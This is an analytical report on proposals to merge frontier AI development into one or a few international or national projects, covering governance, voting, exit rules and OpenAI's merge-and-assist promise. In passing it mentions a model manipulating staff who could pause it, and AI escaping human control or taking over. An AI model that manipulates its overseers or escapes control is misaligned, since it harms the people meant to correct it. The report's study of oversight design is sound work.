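# Merging frontier AI development into one or a few projects, and whether it keeps future choices open

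## What merging frontier AI development would mean

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models, each trying to stay ahead of the rest. Researchers, campaign groups and one of the companies have proposed cutting their number, in some versions to one. States could set up an international laboratory to do all the most advanced training, or a government could merge its country's developers into a single national project. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a more modest promise to stop competing with a rival that was close to a breakthrough and met certain conditions, and to help it instead. Supporters think that fewer developers could slow down together if the technology became dangerous. Critics think that a merged project would have no rivals left to check it, and that the merger might be impossible to undo.

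The six signatories of the Trump administration's accord on AI safety provide a rough list of the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which covers a meeting in December 2026, names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX, a rocket company, is included because Elon Musk merged his AI company xAI with it, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported in February. Excluding Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that train and run AI models, leaves five American companies.

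Whether Amazon and Microsoft belong on the list depends on where one draws the line for the frontier. Amazon released its own model in 2026 and Microsoft is investing in others, according to *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026). The list also leaves out Chinese developers, although they are not far behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei has a stake in how people see that gap, but if he is roughly right, a merger of all five American companies would still leave a competitor no more than about a year behind.

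### The terms of the dispute

A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Selling AI products does not make a company a frontier developer. For example, Apple announced in January 2026 that its future models would build on Google's Gemini models, as Shivam recounts. Apple's customers will use advanced AI, but Google will do the frontier training.

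That training begins with *pre-training*, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a large model, before its developer adapts it to particular uses. Because this stage ties up so much computing power, postponing it is a natural way to slow development. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay its next model by at least six weeks, it postponed the pre-training. Training produces a set of *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic is therefore setting up new computing systems to protect its weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

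*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, but definitions differ. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The difference would matter in an agreement that takes effect when AGI is near, because two companies could look at the same model and disagree about whether the agreement applies.

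*Consolidation* is a fall in the number of independent frontier developers, whether through merger, law, treaty or a company's exit from the market. Google buying Anthropic would be consolidation, because both are frontier developers. The xAI deal was not, because it joined a frontier developer to a rocket company and left the number of frontier developers unchanged.

Much of the disagreement concerns what happens if consolidation turns out to be a mistake. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A government that doubts whether five companies can restrain themselves might wait a year before merging them. Waiting carries some risk, but the government learns something and can still merge them afterwards. The value of waiting depends partly on *reversibility*: how likely it is that a decision can be undone, how quickly, and how much money and effort that would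 take. A legislature can repeal an inspection rule in a single session, but splitting up a merged laboratory would take new owners, new computing centres and staff willing to move. Copying the weights to a successor company would be technically quick, but the laboratory's security staff would have spent years learning to prevent that kind of transfer.

*Capture* occurs when a small group controls a project for its own ends and escapes the checks meant to bind it. The group could be the project's managers or officials of the government that created it. A *coordinated slowdown* is an agreement among developers or states to slow or halt development for a time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing rather than halting, which he calls pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had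 done so. Anthropic's six-week delay was an uncoordinated slowdown, because the company acted alone.

### Four arrangements under one name

Writers use the name "CERN for AI" for proposals that have little in common. CERN is a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. Some of the proposals would merge the existing AI developers. Others would add a new developer, or would pool safety research and leave the existing developers as they are. People also confuse these proposals with plans for licensing or inspection, which aim to reduce some of the same dangers by other means.

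The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses the phrase to mean an international megaproject that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility. This would be a merger even if the companies kept their names and customers, because the facility would be the only frontier developer and the companies would become its users or distributors. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, defends the general idea in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He writes that AI development today is a bit like a world in which a single person makes each building, without the time or expertise to do it well, because builders may not legally team up or do not trust one another's countries. On this view, a merger might improve the work as well as slow it down. Brundage adds that he is not totally sure it is the right plan.

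*CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes something close to the opposite of a merger. It would give Europe the computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models, for the sake of its economy, security and strategic autonomy. Europe may have good reasons to want that, but a successful European laboratory would add another frontier developer, which counts against the proposal if a crowded field makes restraint harder.

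Under licensing or inspection, several developers keep working, and an outside body sets conditions on what they do. The Future of Life Institute describes an international agency that would monitor computing power. Controls on chip imports would allow only countries that had signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices to accumulate large amounts of it. WPXI reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation include mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring self-regulation along the lines of the American body that oversees brokers and investment firms. According to CNA, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. None of these measures is meant to reduce the number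 of developers, though a strict enough licensing authority could drive some out.

Pooling safety research requires the least from the companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has also argued for a CERN for AI, proposed with Anka Reuel a neutral, non-profit international agency in which governments, companies and universities would work together on technical and governance solutions. The companies could share what they learned there about making models safe and still compete to build them.

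Actual proposals combine these arrangements. The Future of Life Institute pairs its central facility with its inspection agency, which would supervise the release of models from the facility. Still, only merging is designed to reduce the number of frontier developers, and evidence for the other arrangements does not support it. If inspectors managed to slow five companies at once, the case for merging them would be weaker, because the main benefit would be available without a merger.

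### The two claims

The case for merging starts from the claim that fewer developers can more easily slow down together, and that within one organisation a director could order a pause. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a pause in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", and complains that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are legally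 challenging and would need government support.

How much a merger would reduce racing depends on which countries' developers it includes. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that Forethought describes as rough, considers a merger of Western developers only. This would remove the race among those developers but leave the race with China. It might even intensify the race with China, by prompting China to centralise too or by creating a project that could not easily stop because its political purpose was to win. Teams inside the merged project might also keep racing one another. Forethought argues that the merger's advantage is smaller when the alternative is several regulated developers, for instance if governments required a central body's approval before anyone trained a significantly more capable model. It expects less racing among Western projects after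 a merger, but "maybe not a lot less".

The case against merging is that having fewer developers makes capture more likely and harder to reverse. Rival developers have the technical knowledge to recognise malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have models of similar strength, so a group that captured one developer would not hold the only powerful system. A merged project could have rules to replace these checks, but Forethought points out that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

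The companies tend to agree that competition is a safeguard, though as competitors they have an interest in that view. OpenAI credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power and rejects a race with a sole winner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more specific reason to want several developers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. A merged project would have no rival companies for its recruits to tell. The evidence is one executive's account of his own firm, and he concedes in the same essay that the commercial race to the bottom is very real.

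Having several developers does not by itself provide a check. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the current race among a handful of unconstrained companies for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He also asks why anyone should let the man whose company is currently winning set the pace.

A merger could make a slowdown easier and also make capture more likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes tight international control, concedes that its treaty would create some pathways to authoritarian rule. It recommends the treaty anyway because it judges that racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is more dangerous, and that the present course carries more authoritarian risk as well. Forethought's analysis starts from similar worries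 but concludes, very tentatively, that centralisation is probably net bad because it concentrates power. One difference is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Forethought's analysis puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledges that many others' estimates are higher. Someone who put it at 50% could accept Forethought's whole account of capture and still want the merger.

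Both supporters and critics of merging can sincerely say they are trying to keep future choices open. People could not undo a permanent dictatorship, but they also could not undo a catastrophe in which hastily built AI killed them or took permanent control. Keeping five independent developers preserves the choice to merge them later only if nothing irreversible happens first.

No single kind of evidence settles which of them is right. Proposal texts show what powers a merged project would have and what checks its designers included, but not whether anybody would obey those checks. Arguments show which assumptions each side depends on. A mathematical model can show how the danger changes with the number of developers or the value of waiting, though the answer is only as good as the numbers and behaviour the modeller assumes. Experiments and simulation games put actual people or AI systems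 into a race or a negotiation, usually for small stakes and a short time. Governments have broken up monopolies or opened them to competitors, and the dates and costs are on record, but a telephone network could not help its owners resist the regulator as a very capable AI might. The AI industry of 2025 and 2026 provides the most direct evidence, but over the shortest period. Much of that evidence comes from companies describing their own conduct, and none of it yet includes a merger among the leading developers.

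## Designs for an international joint project

Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva security-policy institute. Supporters still disagree about its purpose and about whether it should be one facility, a network of sites or only a way to distribute money.

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". In a comment under the 2026 essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, its author says that their aims include creating a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories, setting up an institute to test models, securing computing power for Europe, and building frontier models jointly. The author wrote the comment with Claude, an AI model, so it is a weak guide to the catalogue's details, but other sources also show the variety. ITU's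 *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* lists ICAIN, a decentralised network that Switzerland launched to pool computing power, data and talent, as a "CERN for AI". Swissinfo reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also made the comparison with CERN when she announced a programme of very large data centres.

Chatham House points out that a shared safety laboratory would need privileged access to the companies' models. The companies would therefore have to still exist and agree to provide this access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes this kind of research body, which it calls an AI Safety Project, from a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would widen access to the most advanced systems.

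The important details in the few designs that would merge frontier developers are who joins, who controls the project, whether anyone else may train frontier models, and how the arrangement ends. The designers have written a lot about membership and control but very little about how the project would end.

### Security first, merger later

Brundage divides the work into four steps. Governments and companies would first collaborate on secure chips and data centres. They would aim for level 5, the highest in a security framework from the research organisation RAND and a level meant to keep out the most capable states. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached level 3. During this first step, the companies might share a site's guards and power supply while each kept its own chips.

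The second step is safety research. Companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses and agree on a common policy for training more capable ones. The public would have a say in how much risk to accept. Brundage gives the example of deciding whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next tier of capability.

The participants would wait until the third step to pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step if they do it carelessly, and he expects progress to speed up when it begins. In the fourth step, they would distribute the results, for instance by offering remote access to the best model or releasing weaker ones.

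The order of the steps affects how reversible the project would be. A company that left during the first two steps would still have its models, staff and chips. Leaving would be harder during the later steps, although Brundage hopes that participants could approach them gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Companies could also sign commitments that took effect only once enough others had signed.

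He wants the United States to lead and every country to join eventually. The early members would include the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and countries that matter to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He would also seek some kind of partnership with the European Union, and he thinks nobody can put off the question of China for long. Frontier training outside the project might be illegal, depending on how far the coalition had progressed. At first, members would just use surveillance and espionage to keep track of outsiders.

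Brundage would concentrate the AI physically but spread control over it among several parties, for example by requiring more of them to approve the decisions with the highest stakes. He worries that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the collaboration while it caught up, so he suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random.

He offers these only as ideas for a constitution. He also asks, without answering, how members could wind the project down gracefully if it became an ineffective bureaucracy. For security, he suggests dividing up the algorithmic secrets so that a single leaker could give away only part of them. This would make winding the project down harder, because an engineer who knows only part of the method is less able to start a successor company.

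### An Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He models the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites before they privatised it. MacAskill warns that his specifics are almost certainly off, but he includes a draft treaty in plain English, so readers can work out what his rules would do.

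The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the other four Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill concedes that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. He leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make China more likely to join later. China, the European Union and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy in as non-founding members.

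The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts that because he thinks a project far ahead of its competitors would be able to stop and start development.

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) unless the project approved. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is 50 times that. He thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the limit, would be possible by 2030. Companies outside the project could therefore still train large models, but these might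 fall far behind the project's own.

Countries that stayed out could remain "in good standing" by keeping to the same limit and not attacking members. In return, they would get a share of the profits, paid access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut non-members that were not in good standing out of all AI-related trade.

### Who could outvote the United States

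Votes in Forethought's design go with equity, which the treaty would divide as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. MacAskill intends this, partly because it would be unlikely to join otherwise. Major decisions, which include deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the vote. The nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass them. All the members except the United States would have at most 48%, so they could not pass anything without it, including treaty amendments.

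Under the draft, enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself. The list of major decisions does not include approving a large training run outside the project or changing the 10²⁷ limit. Read literally, the draft would let the United States do either on its own vote, so it could permit an American company to resume frontier training while the other members' companies waited for approval.

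MacAskill's main text includes an important protection that his draft treaty omits. In the main text, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), so any four founders could block it, however small their vote shares. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The eight smaller founders together hold 15%, well short of the third they would need to block a decision by themselves. The United States could get the 14.7 percentage points it lacks from countries that had bought in later, and amend the treaty against the wishes of every other founder.

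The United States' share of the votes also depends on whether the project counts equity that is nonvoting or unsold. Companies can buy equity but get no votes for it, and the project would sell the last 23% in stages. If 22 points or more of the equity were nonvoting or unsold, and the project counted only the remainder, the United States would hold at least two-thirds of the votes by itself. MacAskill writes that it gets 52% of votes, which suggests that he means a fixed share, but the draft treaty only makes votes proportional to equity. A real treaty would have to specify whether nonvoting and unsold equity counts toward the total.

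The physical checks might restrain the United States more than the votes would. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill includes these measures in case the United States tries to seize the data centres once AGI exists.

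The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the split weights. MacAskill also does not specify how many leaders must agree to use a kill switch. If one is enough, New Zealand's prime minister could halt the world's only frontier project, and if all nine must agree, the American president could prevent a shutdown. Even a successful shutdown would leave the limit on outside training in force, so no one else could start a frontier project.

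### Leaving and winding up

The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide whether AGI had been developed. The treaty has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline, and no clause on withdrawing from the project or dissolving it. The obvious legal way to dissolve it is an amendment, which would need the support of the United States and, if the US share of the votes stayed at 52%, of other members too.

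*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members of a treaty without an exit clause generally cannot withdraw unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. They can still end the treaty if all of them consent. A fundamental change of circumstances may also release a member, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks one likely case would be a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the countries inside it.

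Finke considers a different kind of agreement, a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he examined had specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single country. For AI, he recommends a fixed period, at the end of which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories would have time to stay ahead if an outsider started to build.

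Four months would be much less useful to a country leaving a joint project than to one withdrawing from a cap, which still has its own AI companies that can go back to work. Under Forethought's draft, the project owns the models and all other intellectual property, and the remaining founders would hold most of the pieces of the weights. The departing country could build a data centre in four months but would have no model to run in it. An exit clause for a joint project would therefore have to cover who takes the weights, the staff and the chips, as well as the notice period.

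Governments could also use a joint project to relax a ban on frontier development, by allowing one shared laboratory to exceed a limit that still bound everyone else. This would merge frontier development into one project, because companies would lose the right to train frontier models when the ban began and would not regain it when the project opened.

MacAskill's draft lacks a rule about the deadline, and this could matter more than any other omission. If the interim treaty continues until members agree on a replacement, a country that likes the arrangement can keep it by refusing every alternative. If the treaty lapses unless two-thirds vote to renew it, the United States would need support from others to keep the project going. Finke warns that with a fixed expiry date, developers would prepare for the limit to end and interest groups would know exactly when to lobby. Still, an expiry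 date would give the smaller members a power they otherwise lack. MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but this comes last in his list of aims, which runs roughly from most to least important.

### A pilot project and an open share register

Belfield's proposal, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, would start smaller. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase their investment depending on the results. They would bring in the remaining frontier projects only after that, and then seek agreements with adversaries. As in the Future of Life Institute's plan, countries would have to accept international oversight to get access to advanced chips. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

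A pilot has option value because governments would find out whether they could run a shared laboratory before they gave up the independent ones. However, once the remaining projects had joined, none of the plan's five phases would separate them again. The plan also assumes that frontier training will continue to need very large, visible concentrations of chips. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need. If this happened after the merger, members would have given up their independent developers and still be unable to stop outsiders from training frontier models.

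In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an alternative to all of these designs. He would leave development to one or more companies under the host government's rules, and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. Foreigners would get a stake in AGI without having to found an intergovernmental laboratory. His model is easier to reverse than the others, since investors can sell their shares and nobody has to shut down a competitor. However, the host government could override foreign shareholders or take their property, and they would lack the kill switch that MacAskill's design gives smaller founders. Bostrom therefore wants strong protection against expropriation.

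### European plans for another developer

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that Europe's own laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Countries in the EU and the European Economic Area would be members and keep control, with countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada as partners. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership that Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows. The plan would not ban training AI models elsewhere, so Google and OpenAI would carry on as before. If the laboratory failed, Europe would lose the money, but the plan would not have eliminated any existing developer.

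Some people dispute whether such plans deserve the CERN name. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* attributes CERN's success partly to its founding on an international treaty, its purely public funding and its independence from any one country or the European Commission. It says none of the Commission's initiatives follows that model. The Commission's scientific advisers want a distributed institute to help academics use AI in their research. Critics told Science|Business that this plan was too narrow, was too spread out across Europe and lacked a concrete budget.

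In a comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy, a co-author of one CERN for AI piece says they have moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. A European laboratory that fell behind the frontier would not add to the race, but it would also have little influence over the leaders.

### Whether the whole idea is a distraction

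*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes this a general objection. Its author, who helped draft a call for international "red lines" on AI, thinks the politically realistic version is a new laboratory that tries to catch up, which would probably do little for safety. A pause combined with a merger of all the companies would help, in the author's view, but is probably unrealistic. The author would prefer a treaty that forbids the most dangerous activities now, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The EU set some precedent for that order when it passed its AI Act before anyone had defined every technical threshold, then set up an office to administer it.

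The argument depends on the author's view that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will. Someone who thought it mainly lacked research could reasonably want a joint laboratory even if it had no power over anyone. The author also gives rather little evidence that a merger is infeasible. The author thinks that the companies' chief executives have far too much ego, and that even Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders, would resist. Both guesses are plausible, but they leave out what a government could compel the companies to do. The author would happily back a credible plan for a pause and joint development if someone proposed one.

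One reader replied that an IAEA for AI seemed to have replaced the CERN idea. The author answered that this was true only among people who work on AI safety, and that the CERN idea had more money and political support than ever in European industrial policy. The author also claimed that almost nobody argues explicitly for the pause and merger. That is true of the two together, but it understates how many people want the merger. Brundage, MacAskill and the Future of Life Institute have all published designs that would centralise frontier training, although none makes a pause the condition of entry.

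Brundage anticipated the objection that the project is infeasible. He thinks even a few companies and countries could accomplish a great deal on security and safety, so the project isn't all or nothing. This is a good defence of his first two steps but a weaker defence of the third, the merger, because companies could make chips more secure and test one another's models while remaining competitors. MacAskill answers that political feeling might change suddenly, and that governments would then be better off with a detailed plan than with a slogan. He thinks countries that believed AGI was close and feared being left powerless would make demands that look absurd today.

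Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that he would like something of the kind. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company were willing, he replied, "I think so," and described an international CERN in which the best minds would take the final steps to AGI together. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who thought this was easy to say because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. A red-lines treaty would contain roughly those standards, so by his own account governments would need something like that treaty before they could have his CERN.

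## National projects and the promise to merge and assist

Hassabis's CERN-style project would need most of the world to agree first. A government could merge the developers in its own country without other countries' agreement, and a company could choose to drop out of the race. American advisers and researchers have discussed a national project since at least 2024, and OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a rival under certain conditions.

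### Calls for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites this as an example of the pressure for more government control. The army ran the original Manhattan Project, but the Commission proposed a much looser arrangement. Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multi-year contracts and funding, and their supplies would get priority under defence procurement rules. The companies could have kept competing. The Commission also wanted the United States to win a race, so its recommendation does not support merging projects in order to slow down.

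In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected the leading laboratories to merge into it more or less voluntarily, perhaps through contracts like those the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This was mainly a prediction rather than a recommendation. His deadline has not passed, but at the end of 2026 the leading American developers were still separate companies, despite government pressure and some calls to nationalise them.

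The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is a science programme, although the order's reference to the Manhattan Project can make it look like the start of a merged national AI project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. AI companies take part as partners, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all contribute while still competing with each other. The order does not restrict who may train frontier models, and it does not transfer any developer's staff, chips or weights to the government.

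### Contracts, shares and ownership

Government control comes in degrees, and an ordinary contract changes a company the least. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI has such a contract with the Pentagon. The company still trains its own models and competes for customers. When a contract like this runs out, the government can decline to renew it.

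The government could also use compulsory contracts to concentrate frontier AI development without any company changing owners. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, under which the president can make companies accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies and services. If the government used the Act to take most of the available computing power, nobody outside its project could do frontier training. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a de facto ban, though she notes that people dispute whether it would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A president could later lift the order in a day, but the companies might already have missed a generation of models and lost many of their researchers to the project.

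The government could also take shares in AI companies. Not For Private Gain describes an OpenAI proposal that several AI companies give the Trump administration a 5% equity stake. A stake that small would not let the government run the companies, and it would not reduce the number of companies. The government could sell the shares later, but while it held them, officials might be less willing to impose a costly pause on the companies.

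Even a government that owns AI developers directly does not have to merge them. It could buy five laboratories, run them separately and later sell each one. If it had combined their researchers, chips and code, it would have no separate companies left to sell. Reversibility therefore depends less on who owns the developers than on whether anyone has combined them, or has denied outsiders chips for so long that those outsiders cannot catch up.

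### A project that could pause but not dissolve

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already centralised AGI development and considers how to make the project safer. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise it. Drawing on expert interviews, she proposes seven measures: faster reporting of dangers, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, internal auditing and risk monitoring, a team for geopolitical crises, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on using AI to automate the project's own research.

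The pause rules are among the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board having the final say. The president could also order a halt. The project would also have to stop at several checkpoints, including before pre-training and before using a new model internally. To continue, the technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and win the votes of a supermajority of the board.

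Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board partly on two American nuclear-safety bodies, which have up to five members each. If the AGI board had five members and needed four votes to proceed, any two members could stop the work. She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses will probably be necessary.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design shows how a merger could make slowing down easier, because the project could apply one set of thresholds without losing ground to a domestic competitor. Foreign competitors would remain, and she acknowledges that fear of them might lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. She would separate the people who track China's progress from the people who build the AI, so that the trackers would have less reason to exaggerate that progress.

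None of the seven measures would let anyone dissolve the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to "maintain optionality", meaning the ability to quickly give up on building AGI if the evidence suggests that nobody can do so safely. But if the board rejected every safety case for ten years, the project would still have the staff, chips and weights, and nobody else could take over the work. She leaves the concentration of power outside the paper's scope, though her crisis plans include an attempted coup by project insiders, which she thinks might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The act of Congress that would give the board its authority could also set an expiry date and determine who would get the chips and copies of the weights, but she does not propose this.

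### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, the year before it set up a commercial subsidiary. In a passage on long-term safety, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

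This is the *merge-and-assist clause*, although OpenAI did not promise to merge. It could keep the commitment and remain a company with its own owners and products. But frontier development would still consolidate if OpenAI stopped training frontier models, because there would be one fewer developer.

The Charter's promise is separate from the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies tried to define that point. Their 2023 agreement reportedly required systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The clause appears to have ended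 in April 2026. The Charter includes no such profit threshold or expert panel. The comparison suggests that OpenAI could have made its promise much more precise if another party had been able to insist on it.

### Whether the promise still stands

On 26 April 2026, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (2026). He left the promise out but did not claim to be replacing the 2018 Charter. Euronews (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman as rewriting the company's principles and compared the new ones with the Charter. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, promise included, on 16 August, and Not For Private Gain found both there in September. Reports that OpenAI had deleted the promise were therefore wrong, at least until then.

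OpenAI has a legal reason to keep the Charter public. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the original nonprofit. The California Attorney General (2025) did not object, and in return OpenAI agreed in writing that the new company would publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware's attorney general reached a parallel agreement, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes an attorney in that office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

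It is less clear that OpenAI intends to keep the promise. Altman expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI could collaborate for a few months and then resume the race. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guide its work. By November, it was arguing that developers must continue to compete while they agree on common standards. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to state in its first annual report whether it remains committed to the promise and how it has prepared to carry it out. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, so if the company has abandoned the promise, it should say so publicly.

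### The promise as a contract

A rival that thought it qualified for OpenAI's help could not use the California agreement to claim it, because the agreement applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general. The attorney general could take OpenAI to court in San Francisco for removing the Charter, but making OpenAI assist a competitor would be much harder, because the agreement can be read narrowly as requiring OpenAI only to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain reads the agreement as renewing OpenAI's commitment to the promise, but concedes that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

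OpenAI may also be able to change the wording of the 2018 Charter. The agreement requires no notice before it does so. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the mission in the company's "Delaware charter", but that phrase refers to the certificate of incorporation. The agreement also leaves unclear whether the company must keep publishing the 2018 Charter as it stood in October 2025 or could publish an amended version.

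In practice, OpenAI's directors would decide. On safety and security issues, the agreement requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule could reasonably be read to cover a decision to stop and assist, because the promise appears in the Charter under the heading of long-term safety. If the rule did not apply, the directors could weigh the cost to investors, which would be enormous. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it defines safety and security issues.

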